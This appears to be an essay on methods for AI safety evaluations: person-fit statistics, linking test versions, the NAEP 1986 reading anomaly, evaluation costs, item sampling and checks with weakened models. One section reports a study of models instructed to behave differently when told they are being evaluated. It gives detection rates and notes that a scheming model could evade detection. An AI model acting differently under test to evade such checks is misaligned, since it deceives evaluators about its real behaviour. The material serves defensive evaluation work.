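where L is the natural logarithm of the probability of the observed answers. For Ana, L is −0.98. The IRT model predicts an average of −2.28 and a standard deviation of 1.43, so l_z = 1.30 / 1.43, or about 0.9. A strongly negative value means that the answers are very unlikely for someone with that score.

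Cara may have copied the answers to the hard questions or failed the easy ones on purpose. The statistic doesn't show which, but either is a reason to distrust the score. The contradiction appears only because the test has both easy and hard items. If the test had contained only the three hard items, Cara would have a perfect score and look like an excellent student, while only the three easy ones would make Cara look like a very weak student.

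Items near a test-taker's ability are nearly useless for this check. Failing an item instead of passing it lowers L by ln(P / (1 − P)), where P is the chance of a pass. That is 6.9 if P is 99.9% and 2.2 if P is 90%, but zero if P is 50%. An adaptive test selects items that the model has about an even chance of passing, and these are the least useful for checking whether its pattern of passes and failures makes sense.

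The formula is hard to apply to all-pass items, because the results don't determine their difficulty and so P is unknown. An evaluator can still check these items for unexpected failures. If a new model solves advanced programming tasks but fails ten simple ones that every other model passes, the evaluator should find out why before using its score to rule out a dangerous capability.

All-fail items can give the opposite warning. If a model with average results elsewhere passes several of them, it may have seen the answers. Even an item with a wrong answer key can help, because a model that has to write its own answer and gives the same wrong number as the key has quite possibly learned the key.

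### Models told to be careful under test

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested whether person-fit could detect models that behave more safely in an evaluation than they normally would. They call this *sandbagging*, though the word more often means hiding a skill. They added an instruction to 196 harmful requests from HarmBench, telling the model that it was being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. One version of the instruction was plain, one gave the model a persona and one offered an incentive.

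In some runs, the instruction applied to every request. In others, it applied only to the harm category where the model was weakest, or only when a trigger phrase appeared. The researchers calculated l_z for each run without using any results from the same model's normal behaviour.

They flagged any run with an l_z of −0.87 or lower. They chose this cut-off to set the false-alarm rate at 10%, since 10% of 171 models running normally fell at or below it. The table shows how many runs they caught.

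| When the model was extra cautious | Plain | Persona | Incentive | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In its weakest category | 10 of 11 | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 90% |
| When the trigger phrase appeared | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 97% |
| On every request | 2 of 11 | 2 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 35% |

Person-fit caught 80% to 100% of the selective cases, depending on the instruction, but only 35% of the uniform ones. A model that is cautious in just one category passes items it would normally fail but still fails easier ones elsewhere, whereas a model that is more cautious about everything looks much like one that really is stricter.

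To catch the uniform cases, the researchers gave models a 40-item test and compared the result with an earlier estimate of the same model's ability. Uniform caution typically raised the estimate by 1.69 units, while selective caution raised it by only 0.24 to 0.35. This second check caught 84% of the uniform cases, and the two checks together caught 94% to 97% of all three kinds. The second check needs trustworthy past results, so it doesn't work for a new model or one that was already sandbagging when the evaluator first tested it.

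These rates are uncertain because each cell of the table covers only 10 or 11 runs. With eight of ten caught, the true rate could plausibly be from 44% to 97%. The 10% false-alarm rate is for person-fit alone, and adding a second check gives an honest model another chance to be wrongly flagged. Even with person-fit alone, if 5% of the runs in an audit were selective sandbagging, only about a third of the flags would be correct.

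The models were also following a simple instruction. The researchers acknowledge that a model that schemes against its evaluators might be harder to catch, because it could vary its responses more cleverly from one dataset to another.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had removed all items without variation before these audits, so the results support keeping easy items that a few models fail, but only indirectly support keeping items that every model passes. The results also don't show that an audit needs every item. Among the runs with the plain instruction in which the model was cautious only in its weakest category, person-fit caught all 11 using 100 of the 196 items and ten using the full set.

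Items that some models pass and others fail are clearly better for another kind of audit, which has to tell models apart. A company that sells access to a model might quietly replace it with a cheaper one. An evaluator can check for this by comparing new responses with stored ones. The researchers re-collected responses from 16 services on 500 chosen items each and correctly identified 13 of the 14 distinct models behind them.

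### Items that connect one version of a test to the next

Evaluators also need to know whether scores from different versions of a test are comparable. Suppose last year's leading models averaged 60% on a capability test, and this year's models average 60% on a version with half the items replaced. On the items both versions share, the average has risen from 60% to 90%, so the models have improved. They average 30% on the new items, which are therefore harder than the ones they replaced. The overall averages alone would not show either change. Using shared items to compare versions is called *linking*.

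An item that every current model passes may have separated models well a year ago. If 12 of last year's 20 models passed an item and all 20 of this year's do, its variance is zero in the current panel but 0.16 in the two panels together. An evaluator who looks only at the current panel will drop it. If the other shared items are dropped too, none will remain to link the two versions of the evaluation.

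Shared items that every new model passes can show that models have improved, but not by how much. Suppose last year's models all had ability 0 and passed each of 20 items 60% of the time, and a new model passes all 20. If the items have a discrimination of 1, the new model's ability is probably at least 1.4, but it could be far higher. To measure the improvement, the evaluator also needs shared items that were too hard for most of last year's models.

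The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests samples of American students, has faced this problem for decades. As Shepard (2022) explains in *NAEP Framework and Trend Considerations*, a test has to stay the same to measure change, but it has to be revised as schools teach new things. After a redesign in 1984, NAEP continued to give a smaller version of its original test alongside the new one, according to NAGB, the board that sets its policy.

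Ho (2022), in *Measuring Change in a Changing World*, argues that a fixed set of shared items will eventually fail as the content of teaching changes. Ho prefers using items as links for some years, then retiring them as newer ones take over. Economists similarly replace old products in the basket of goods they use to measure inflation. On this view, linking is a reason to keep an all-pass item through the next few versions, but not permanently.

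This approach makes comparisons over long periods less precise, because every link adds some error. If each link has an independent standard error of one point, a comparison across four links has a standard error of two points. Since what students learn changes gradually, Ho wants scores to be comparable within any period of four to eight years, rather than strictly comparable with the first year of a test. An AI developer may want comparisons that reach back further, to check whether a new model is still as safe as the company's first one.

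### The reading scores of 1986

Shared items aren't enough if the rest of the test changes. NAEP's 1986 results seemed to show that American 9- and 17-year-olds had become much worse at reading in only two years. The 13-year-olds had improved slightly, and other reading tests showed no similar fall. Rothman (1988) reported in *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts* that NAEP's director said everyone would have noticed a real drop. NAEP delayed publishing the results while it looked for an explanation.

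*The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly* (Beaton, Ferris and colleagues, 1988) ruled out errors in sampling, scaling and quality control. It couldn't rule out the changes that NAEP had made to the assessment, and the existing data gave no way to estimate their effect.

A separate panel of 15 experts blamed the decline on changes in the test's design and administration. Students had taken it 22 days earlier in the year than in 1984 and had answered more questions about their background. The panel also thought the 1984 scores might have been unusually high. Rothman (1988) reports in *NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design* that one member, the reading researcher Jeanne Chall, disagreed and argued that the decline was real and partly caused by schools moving away from phonics.

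To settle the question, NAEP gave both the 1984 and the 1986 versions to samples of students in 1988. Random samples from the same year should read equally well, so a large gap between their scores would have to come from the tests. In *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment*, Zwick, Beaton and colleagues (1990) concluded that reading had declined slightly by 1986 and recovered by 1988, and that most of the apparent fall probably came from asking the 1984 questions in a different context. They advised, "When measuring change, do not change the measure."

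*'Anomaly' in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed* (Rothman, 1990) reports that the 1986 results were still not fully understood and that NAEP again left them out of its report on trends. A chart from the National Center for Education Statistics goes straight from 1984 to 1988.

NAEP's *Context Effects* (2008) describes how the organisation guards against such errors. NAEP keeps questions together in fixed blocks and uses identical test forms, timings and conditions to measure small changes. Where possible, it links two versions of a test by giving them to equivalent random samples of students instead of relying on shared questions.

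AI evaluators usually run each item separately, so item order matters less than it does for students. But as with regression checks, they need to keep the old settings, such as the system prompt, token budget and marking model, along with the old items.

Safety evaluators also have an advantage over NAEP, because the same model can take both versions of a test without getting tired or remembering the questions. This works only if the old model is still available and hasn't changed. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that one online service's results on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, changed on 33.6% of the items over two months, when ordinary variation would have accounted for about 2%. An evaluator who had used that service to link two tests would have mistaken a change in the model for a difference between the tests.

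## The cost of keeping all items, and when to remove one

Evaluators who keep every item have to pay to run and mark each one on every new model. They also risk relying on items whose answers have leaked, and on long lists of passes that prove little. These problems are good reasons to want a shorter evaluation, but evaluators can deal with most of them by running some items less often and reporting those items separately. They then need to delete only items with a specific fault.

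### What an item costs

One result costs anywhere from a fraction of a cent to hundreds of dollars. Spagliardi and colleagues ran 29 models on two multiple-choice benchmarks for about $100, or roughly three hundredths of a cent per answer. At that price, running 600 items that every model passes costs 16 cents per model, so deleting them to save money makes no sense.

Agent tasks, in which a model works through many steps with tools, cost far more. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor et al., 2026) reports 21,730 runs, covering nine models and nine benchmarks, for about $40,000. That is about $1.84 per run, or $1,100 for 600 tasks. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) gives a cost of about $9,500 for one full test on PaperBench, where an agent has to reproduce 20 research papers. That includes about $1,300 for marking.

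Repeated runs multiply these costs, so running every task on the leaderboard eight times would cost about $320,000. Evaluations also take people's time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR runs each task six times, which comes to about 1,000 runs per model. These runs should take a day, but the whole evaluation usually takes at least one or two weeks because equipment fails, tasks need repairs and people have to check suspicious runs for cheating.

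The case for a shorter test is therefore strongest for long agent tasks, but agent benchmarks are also the hardest to shorten. Hugging Face reports that researchers have cut the cost of some question-and-answer benchmarks by a factor of 100 to 200 while nearly preserving the ranking of models, but have managed only a factor of 2 to 3.5 for agent benchmarks. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026), the source of the second figure, keeps only tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier attempts passed. This removes all unanimous items, but also tasks with a pass rate of, for example, 80%.

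Choosing items at random can also preserve a ranking. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), rankings based on 15 random tasks per benchmark had an average correlation of 0.93 with the rankings from the full benchmarks, at an estimated saving of 82%. With 30 tasks, the correlation was 0.98.

Evaluators can also save money without dropping any items. Microsoft's *Making evaluations cost-efficient* describes how the company rearranged the prompts it sends to marking models so that it could reuse earlier processing. In its agent evaluations, the reused share of the prompt text rose from under 1% to about 70%. Hugging Face recommends that evaluators publish their detailed results so that others don't pay to repeat the same runs.

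Evaluators can also save compute by no longer repeating an item once more runs would add little. The AI Security Institute, which notes that some evaluations now need hundreds of millions of tokens, released a tool with *Optimal stopping* (2026) that ends the runs when an estimate is precise or stable enough. METR's results suggest that the savings could be large. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT‑5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

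But a result stable enough for a ranking may be too imprecise for an alarm. After three passes in a row, the failure rate on an item could still be as high as 63%. An evaluator who uses such a tool on all-pass items should therefore set the precision for the whole group, because the alarm measures the group's failure rate.

### Leaked answers, high averages and empty passes

The longer an item stays in use, the more likely it is that a model has seen it in training or can look it up. Kapoor and colleagues found agents that searched for the benchmark online instead of solving the task. In December 2025, they also had to drop one set-up from their leaderboard because that set-up leaked data.

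A leaked all-pass item can still catch some regressions, although passes become less trustworthy. If a model gives harmful instructions even after seeing the right response, the developer has even more reason to worry. A leak does more damage to an all-fail capability task, because the first success may come from copying. In both cases, the evaluator can write a new version of the item with different details and compare the results. A model that passes the old version and fails the new one has probably learned the old wording.

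Easy items also raise the average. A model that passes all 600 all-pass items, 150 of the 300 split items and none of the 100 all-fail items scores 75%. Adding another 1,000 all-pass items raises the score to 87.5% without any change in the model. This is a good reason not to rely on a single average, but the developer doesn't need to remove the items to fix it. If the developer reports the three groups separately, the model still scores 50% on the split items however many easy ones there are.

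False reassurance is harder to deal with. According to Hugging Face, an agent that does nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks in the original version of tau-bench, a test of customer service. Some tasks require leaving a booking unchanged, which an idle agent does. Similarly, a model that returns an empty response passes every item that tests whether it declines a harmful request. Such an item can still be useful, but the evaluation also needs harmless requests that a good model would answer.

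Suppose 200 of the 600 all-pass items would record a pass whatever the model did. Then only 400 items are real tests, and the highest plausible failure rate is about 0.75% instead of 0.5%. If the 200 include every item about one behaviour, the evaluation doesn't test that behaviour. The evaluator has to find these items by checking whether each all-pass item can record a failure.

### How Google and Facebook run fewer tests

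Large software companies face the same cost problem with tests that nearly always pass. *Taming Google-Scale Continuous Testing* (Memon, Gao and colleagues, 2017) reports that Google had two billion lines of code, about one change per second and 150 million test runs a day. Testing every change separately was too expensive, so Google grouped changes into batches, which covered about 45 minutes at busy times, and ran each affected test once per batch.

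Memon and colleagues examined one month of results from early 2016, covering 5.56 million tests. About 91% passed at least once and never failed, while 15,893 failed and never passed. After the researchers set aside tests with erratic results, only 68,466 (1.2%) showed that a change had broken or fixed something. A filter that kept only tests with varying results would have deleted more than nine tenths of the tests. The researchers proposed running tests less often if they almost never fail.

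The researchers counted the steps between each test and the changed code to decide which tests to run. If a test uses one package and that package uses the changed file, the test is two steps away. Tests more than ten steps away hardly ever revealed a fault. In a simulation, leaving them out saved 42% of the computing resources and missed no breakages. However, they found the ten-step limit in the same data, and they warn it may not hold for other companies.

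*Predictive test selection* describes how Facebook trained a statistical model on past code changes and their test results. For each new change, the system predicts each test's chance of failing and runs the tests most likely to fail. It runs a third of the tests that depend on the changed code, yet catches more than 99.9% of faulty changes before other engineers see them. A faulty change counts as caught if at least one test fails, so the system can skip a test if another one reveals the same fault.

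Both companies supplement the short run with fuller testing. Facebook tests every change exhaustively before it reaches users. Google engineers run some tests before a change enters the shared code and more comprehensive ones in batches afterwards, according to *What Breaks Google*.

Full runs are necessary partly because any selection of tests will miss some failures, and partly because they show how many it misses. Facebook retrains its test-selection system on recent results and checks the system's predictions against them. If a company ran only the tests its system rated likely to fail, it would never see the others fail, so the system's predictions would appear to be right.

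Running the full set only periodically makes a new failure harder to trace, because any change since the last full run could have caused it. An AI developer who saves intermediate versions can find where the failure began with a few extra tests. If a full run after ten versions reveals a new failure, the developer can test the failed items on a version in the middle and keep halving the range. This takes at most four tests, provided that the behaviour broke once and stayed broken.

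AI developers can copy the schedule more easily than the selection, because they can't map which responses a round of training will affect, and few have enough past regressions to train a system like Facebook's. Until they can select items that way, running a random sample of items between full runs is a reasonable substitute. It is also safer than deleting items permanently, which led to many missed failures in the software experiments described earlier.

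### How many items to sample

Suppose that 12 of the 600 all-pass items break in a new version, and that the model now fails them every time. The chance that a random sample of k items includes at least one of the 12 is

1 − C(588, k) / C(600, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The last column of the table shows the same chance if only two items break.

| Items in the random sample | At least one of 12 broken items | At least one of 2 broken items |
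|---|---|---|
| 15 | 26% | 5% |
| 30 | 46% | 10% |
| 50 | 65% | 16% |
| 150 | 97% | 44% |
| 300 | more than 99.9% | 75% |

A sample of 15 tasks per benchmark was enough to rank agents well, but on this set a sample that size would miss the regression about three times in four. A sample of 150, a quarter of the set, has a 97% chance of including a failure, or about 80% if the model fails the broken items only half the time.

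The developer can improve on this by rotating the items. If each version gets a different 150, the developer will have run all 600 after four versions, including any broken one. With a fresh random draw each time, an item would have a 32% chance of being left out of all four rounds.

Grouping the items by behaviour also helps. Suppose the 600 items cover 50 behaviours with 12 items each. If a whole behaviour breaks, a sample of one item per behaviour always includes one of the 12 affected items, while an ordinary random sample of 50 items has a 65% chance of including any. This works only as well as the grouping, since a regression can affect half of one group or cut across several. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (2026) raises a similar concern, that a partial run can save money but cover the wrong groups of tasks.

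A single failure in a small sample is weak evidence that the model has changed. An unchanged model that fails 0.1% of the time has about a 14% chance of failing at least once in 150 runs. The developer should therefore rerun the failed item, as it would after a full run, and also rerun the rest of the item's group.

### What the BestRand study found

*Random Is Almost Enough?* (Ling, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) found that most random samples of items reproduce a model's full score with small errors, but a few give large ones. Models tend to pass and fail the same items, so a sample that happens to contain too many easy items raises all their scores together, and testing more models does not average this error away.

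The size of the shared error depends on how much the items differ in difficulty:

s = √[(N − k) / (k(N − 1))] × standard deviation of the items' pass rates

where N is the number of items in the benchmark and k is the number in the sample. Take the example with 600 all-pass, 100 all-fail and 300 split items, and suppose that half the models pass each split item. The standard deviation of the pass rates is 0.335, so for a random sample of 50 items s is about 4.6 percentage points. The developer can remove this error by always drawing 30 all-pass, 15 split and 5 all-fail items. With real split items, which differ in difficulty, some of it would remain.

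Ling, Zhong and colleagues propose BestRand, a method for reducing the large errors without sorting the items. It randomly draws a pool of up to four times as many items as the final test needs and runs five models on the pool. It then draws 128 candidate samples from the pool and keeps the one on which the five models' scores best match their scores on the whole pool. The researchers tested BestRand on 70 benchmarks. The table gives the average error in percentage points, including for TinyBenchmarks, which uses IRT.

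| Method | 44 text benchmarks, 2% of items | 44 text benchmarks, 20% of items | 10 agent benchmarks, 2% of items | 10 agent benchmarks, 20% of items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 7.4 | 2.1 | 13.3 | 3.7 |
| BestRand | 6.3 | 1.7 | 11.9 | 3.1 |
| TinyBenchmarks | 7.5 | 2.3 | 13.1 | 3.8 |

The improvement over a plain random sample is modest, and 2% samples work poorly on agent benchmarks with any method. When the researchers chose items with older models and tested newer ones, the errors were 2.0 points for random samples, 1.7 for BestRand and 2.3 for TinyBenchmarks. Every method that fitted its predictions to past results did worse than random choice in this test, which agrees with what Bowyer and colleagues found on stronger models.

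These are errors in the score, and a small score error is weak evidence about rare failures. If the five models pass all 600 easy items, their results can't help BestRand choose among those items. It would probably keep about the right number of all-pass items, but it would be about as likely as plain random choice to include one of the 12 that models later fail.

### Checking that an all-pass item can fail

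Programmers check their tests by planting faults, a method called *mutation testing*. A tool makes a small change to a working program, such as deleting a line or reversing a condition, and then runs the tests. If at least one test fails, the tests can detect that fault. If they all pass, either the tests have a gap or the change didn't affect what the program does.

Evaluators can check all-pass items much as they use a reference solution to check an all-fail item. The easiest check doesn't require running a model. The evaluator writes an unsafe response by hand and applies the marking rule to it, to an empty response, and to an unsafe response that begins like a refusal. If the rule passes the unsafe responses, the item's all-pass result is no evidence that the models responded safely.

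The next step is to find a model that fails. Older models are convenient because evaluators often have their responses on file. A deliberately weakened model is a better test of a particular behaviour. A developer can use a version trained only to be helpful, like the one Anthropic used in its influence test, or retrain a model to drop one safe behaviour. The insecure-code experiment on GPT‑4o produced such a model, which failed questions that the original always passed. Finding a model that fails would also meet Woodson's demand that an item vary across the whole range of relevant test-takers.

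| Response or model | Result on the item | What the evaluator can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe response written by hand | Pass | The marking rule is faulty |
| Unsafe response written by hand | Fail | The rule can detect this kind of unsafe response |
| Weakened model | Fail, with an unsafe response | The item can detect the loss of the behaviour |
| Weakened model | Fail, with a garbled response | The weakening damaged the model's general ability |
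| Weakened model | Pass | The item may be too easy, or the weakening left this behaviour intact |

Only the last result is ambiguous, as in mutation testing. If one weakened model passes an item, an evaluator should try another kind of weakening before deleting the item. If several models that freely help with similar requests all pass it, the item probably either contains no harmful request or is worded in a way that reveals it's a test.

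This check doesn't have to be expensive, since the evaluator needs to do it only once per item. If a weakened model fails an item half the time, five runs have a 97% chance of showing at least one failure. Running 600 items five times on each of three weakened models takes 9,000 runs, which would cost about $2.50 at the price of the multiple-choice answers, but about $16,600 at the average price of the leaderboard's agent runs. For agent tasks, a developer might therefore check a sample from each group. A capable model without safeguards is dangerous in itself, so the developer also has to keep it secure.

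### Three sets with separate results

An evaluator can divide the items into three sets by the panel's results. The table shows a possible schedule for the 1,000-item example.

| Set | On each intermediate version | Before release | Result to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 split items | All | All | Share passed, for ranking |
| 600 all-pass items | 50, one per behaviour, in rotation | All | Number of failures and which items failed |
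| 100 all-fail items, after checking | None | All, with repeated attempts | Each success, with the record of the run |

In the all-pass set, failures are cause for alarm when there are more of them than expected from the old version. In the all-fail set, even one genuine success on a dangerous-capability task is cause for alarm, but a success on a behaviour item is good news.

The schedule costs only a little more than deleting the items. Suppose the items are agent tasks that cost $1.84 per run, and the developer tests 20 intermediate versions and releases the last one.

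| Plan | Runs | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 items on every version | 20,000 | $36,800 |
| 300 split items only | 6,000 | $11,000 |
| 300 split and 50 all-pass items on every version, the other 650 on the last | 7,650 | $14,100 |

The developer gets a regression check on every version and a complete run on the released one for about $3,000 more than the cost of running the split items alone. If the developer has to rule out even a 10% success rate on each dangerous task, making the required 29 attempts at each of the 100 all-fail tasks adds about $5,200. The actual cost could be much higher, since a model that can't finish a task may keep working until its budget runs out.

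Evaluators should date their lists of all-pass, split and all-fail items, because items move between them. An all-fail item becomes a split item in the next panel once a model solves it, and a year later it may be all-pass. Evaluators should publish the lists that applied when each model took the test, so that readers can tell a change in the model from a change in the lists.

Several parts of this scheme are established practice. Anthropic recommends separate suites for improvement and regression, and a reference solution for every task. Google and Facebook combine partial runs with fuller ones, and programmers have long planted faults to check their tests. Ling and colleagues write in their survey that short tests are useful during development, but that researchers often still need the full benchmark for formal reports.

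Other parts of the scheme are inference. Dividing items into three sets with two alarms combines practices from different fields, as does using weakened models to check individual all-pass items. The sampling figures are calculated on the assumptions that broken items fail consistently and that the groups match how models break. A developer could test the scheme by applying it to past model versions with known regressions and counting how many of those regressions it catches.

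### Grounds for removing an item

An evaluator who keeps unanimous items still needs to remove bad ones. Four grounds are defensible, and each requires evidence about the item itself.

An item is broken if its instructions are unclear, its answer key is wrong or its marking rule gives the wrong result. The evaluator should repair it if possible, then run at least one old model on the repaired version. Ling and colleagues distinguish repair from compression because repair deliberately changes the results, and they say that a repaired benchmark needs to be validated as a new one.

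Evaluators should remove a leaked item if its main use was to signal when a model could pass it, as with the success alarm. If the item still helps catch failures and takes few resources to run, they can keep it in the all-pass set with a note about the leak and add an unpublished variant.

Someone has to read the items to find duplicates, because software that looks for items with the same results would treat all 600 all-pass items as copies of one another. Two items are duplicates if no plausible model would pass one and fail the other, for instance because they differ only in a comma. A different name or number may be enough to expose a failure, as Kim and colleagues found in mathematics problems, so small variations can be worth keeping.

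An item is no longer relevant when the risk or rule behind it has gone. A developer may have withdrawn the tool that the item tests, or changed its policy so that a response the developer once wanted is now wrong. A capability task that all leading models solve is still relevant if someone needs it to test weaker open-weight models.

Whenever evaluators remove an item, they should record why and archive the item, its marking rule and the old responses. Storage costs almost nothing compared with running the tests. If a later model behaves badly in the area the item covered, evaluators can run the item again and check the old responses to see whether earlier models did the same.
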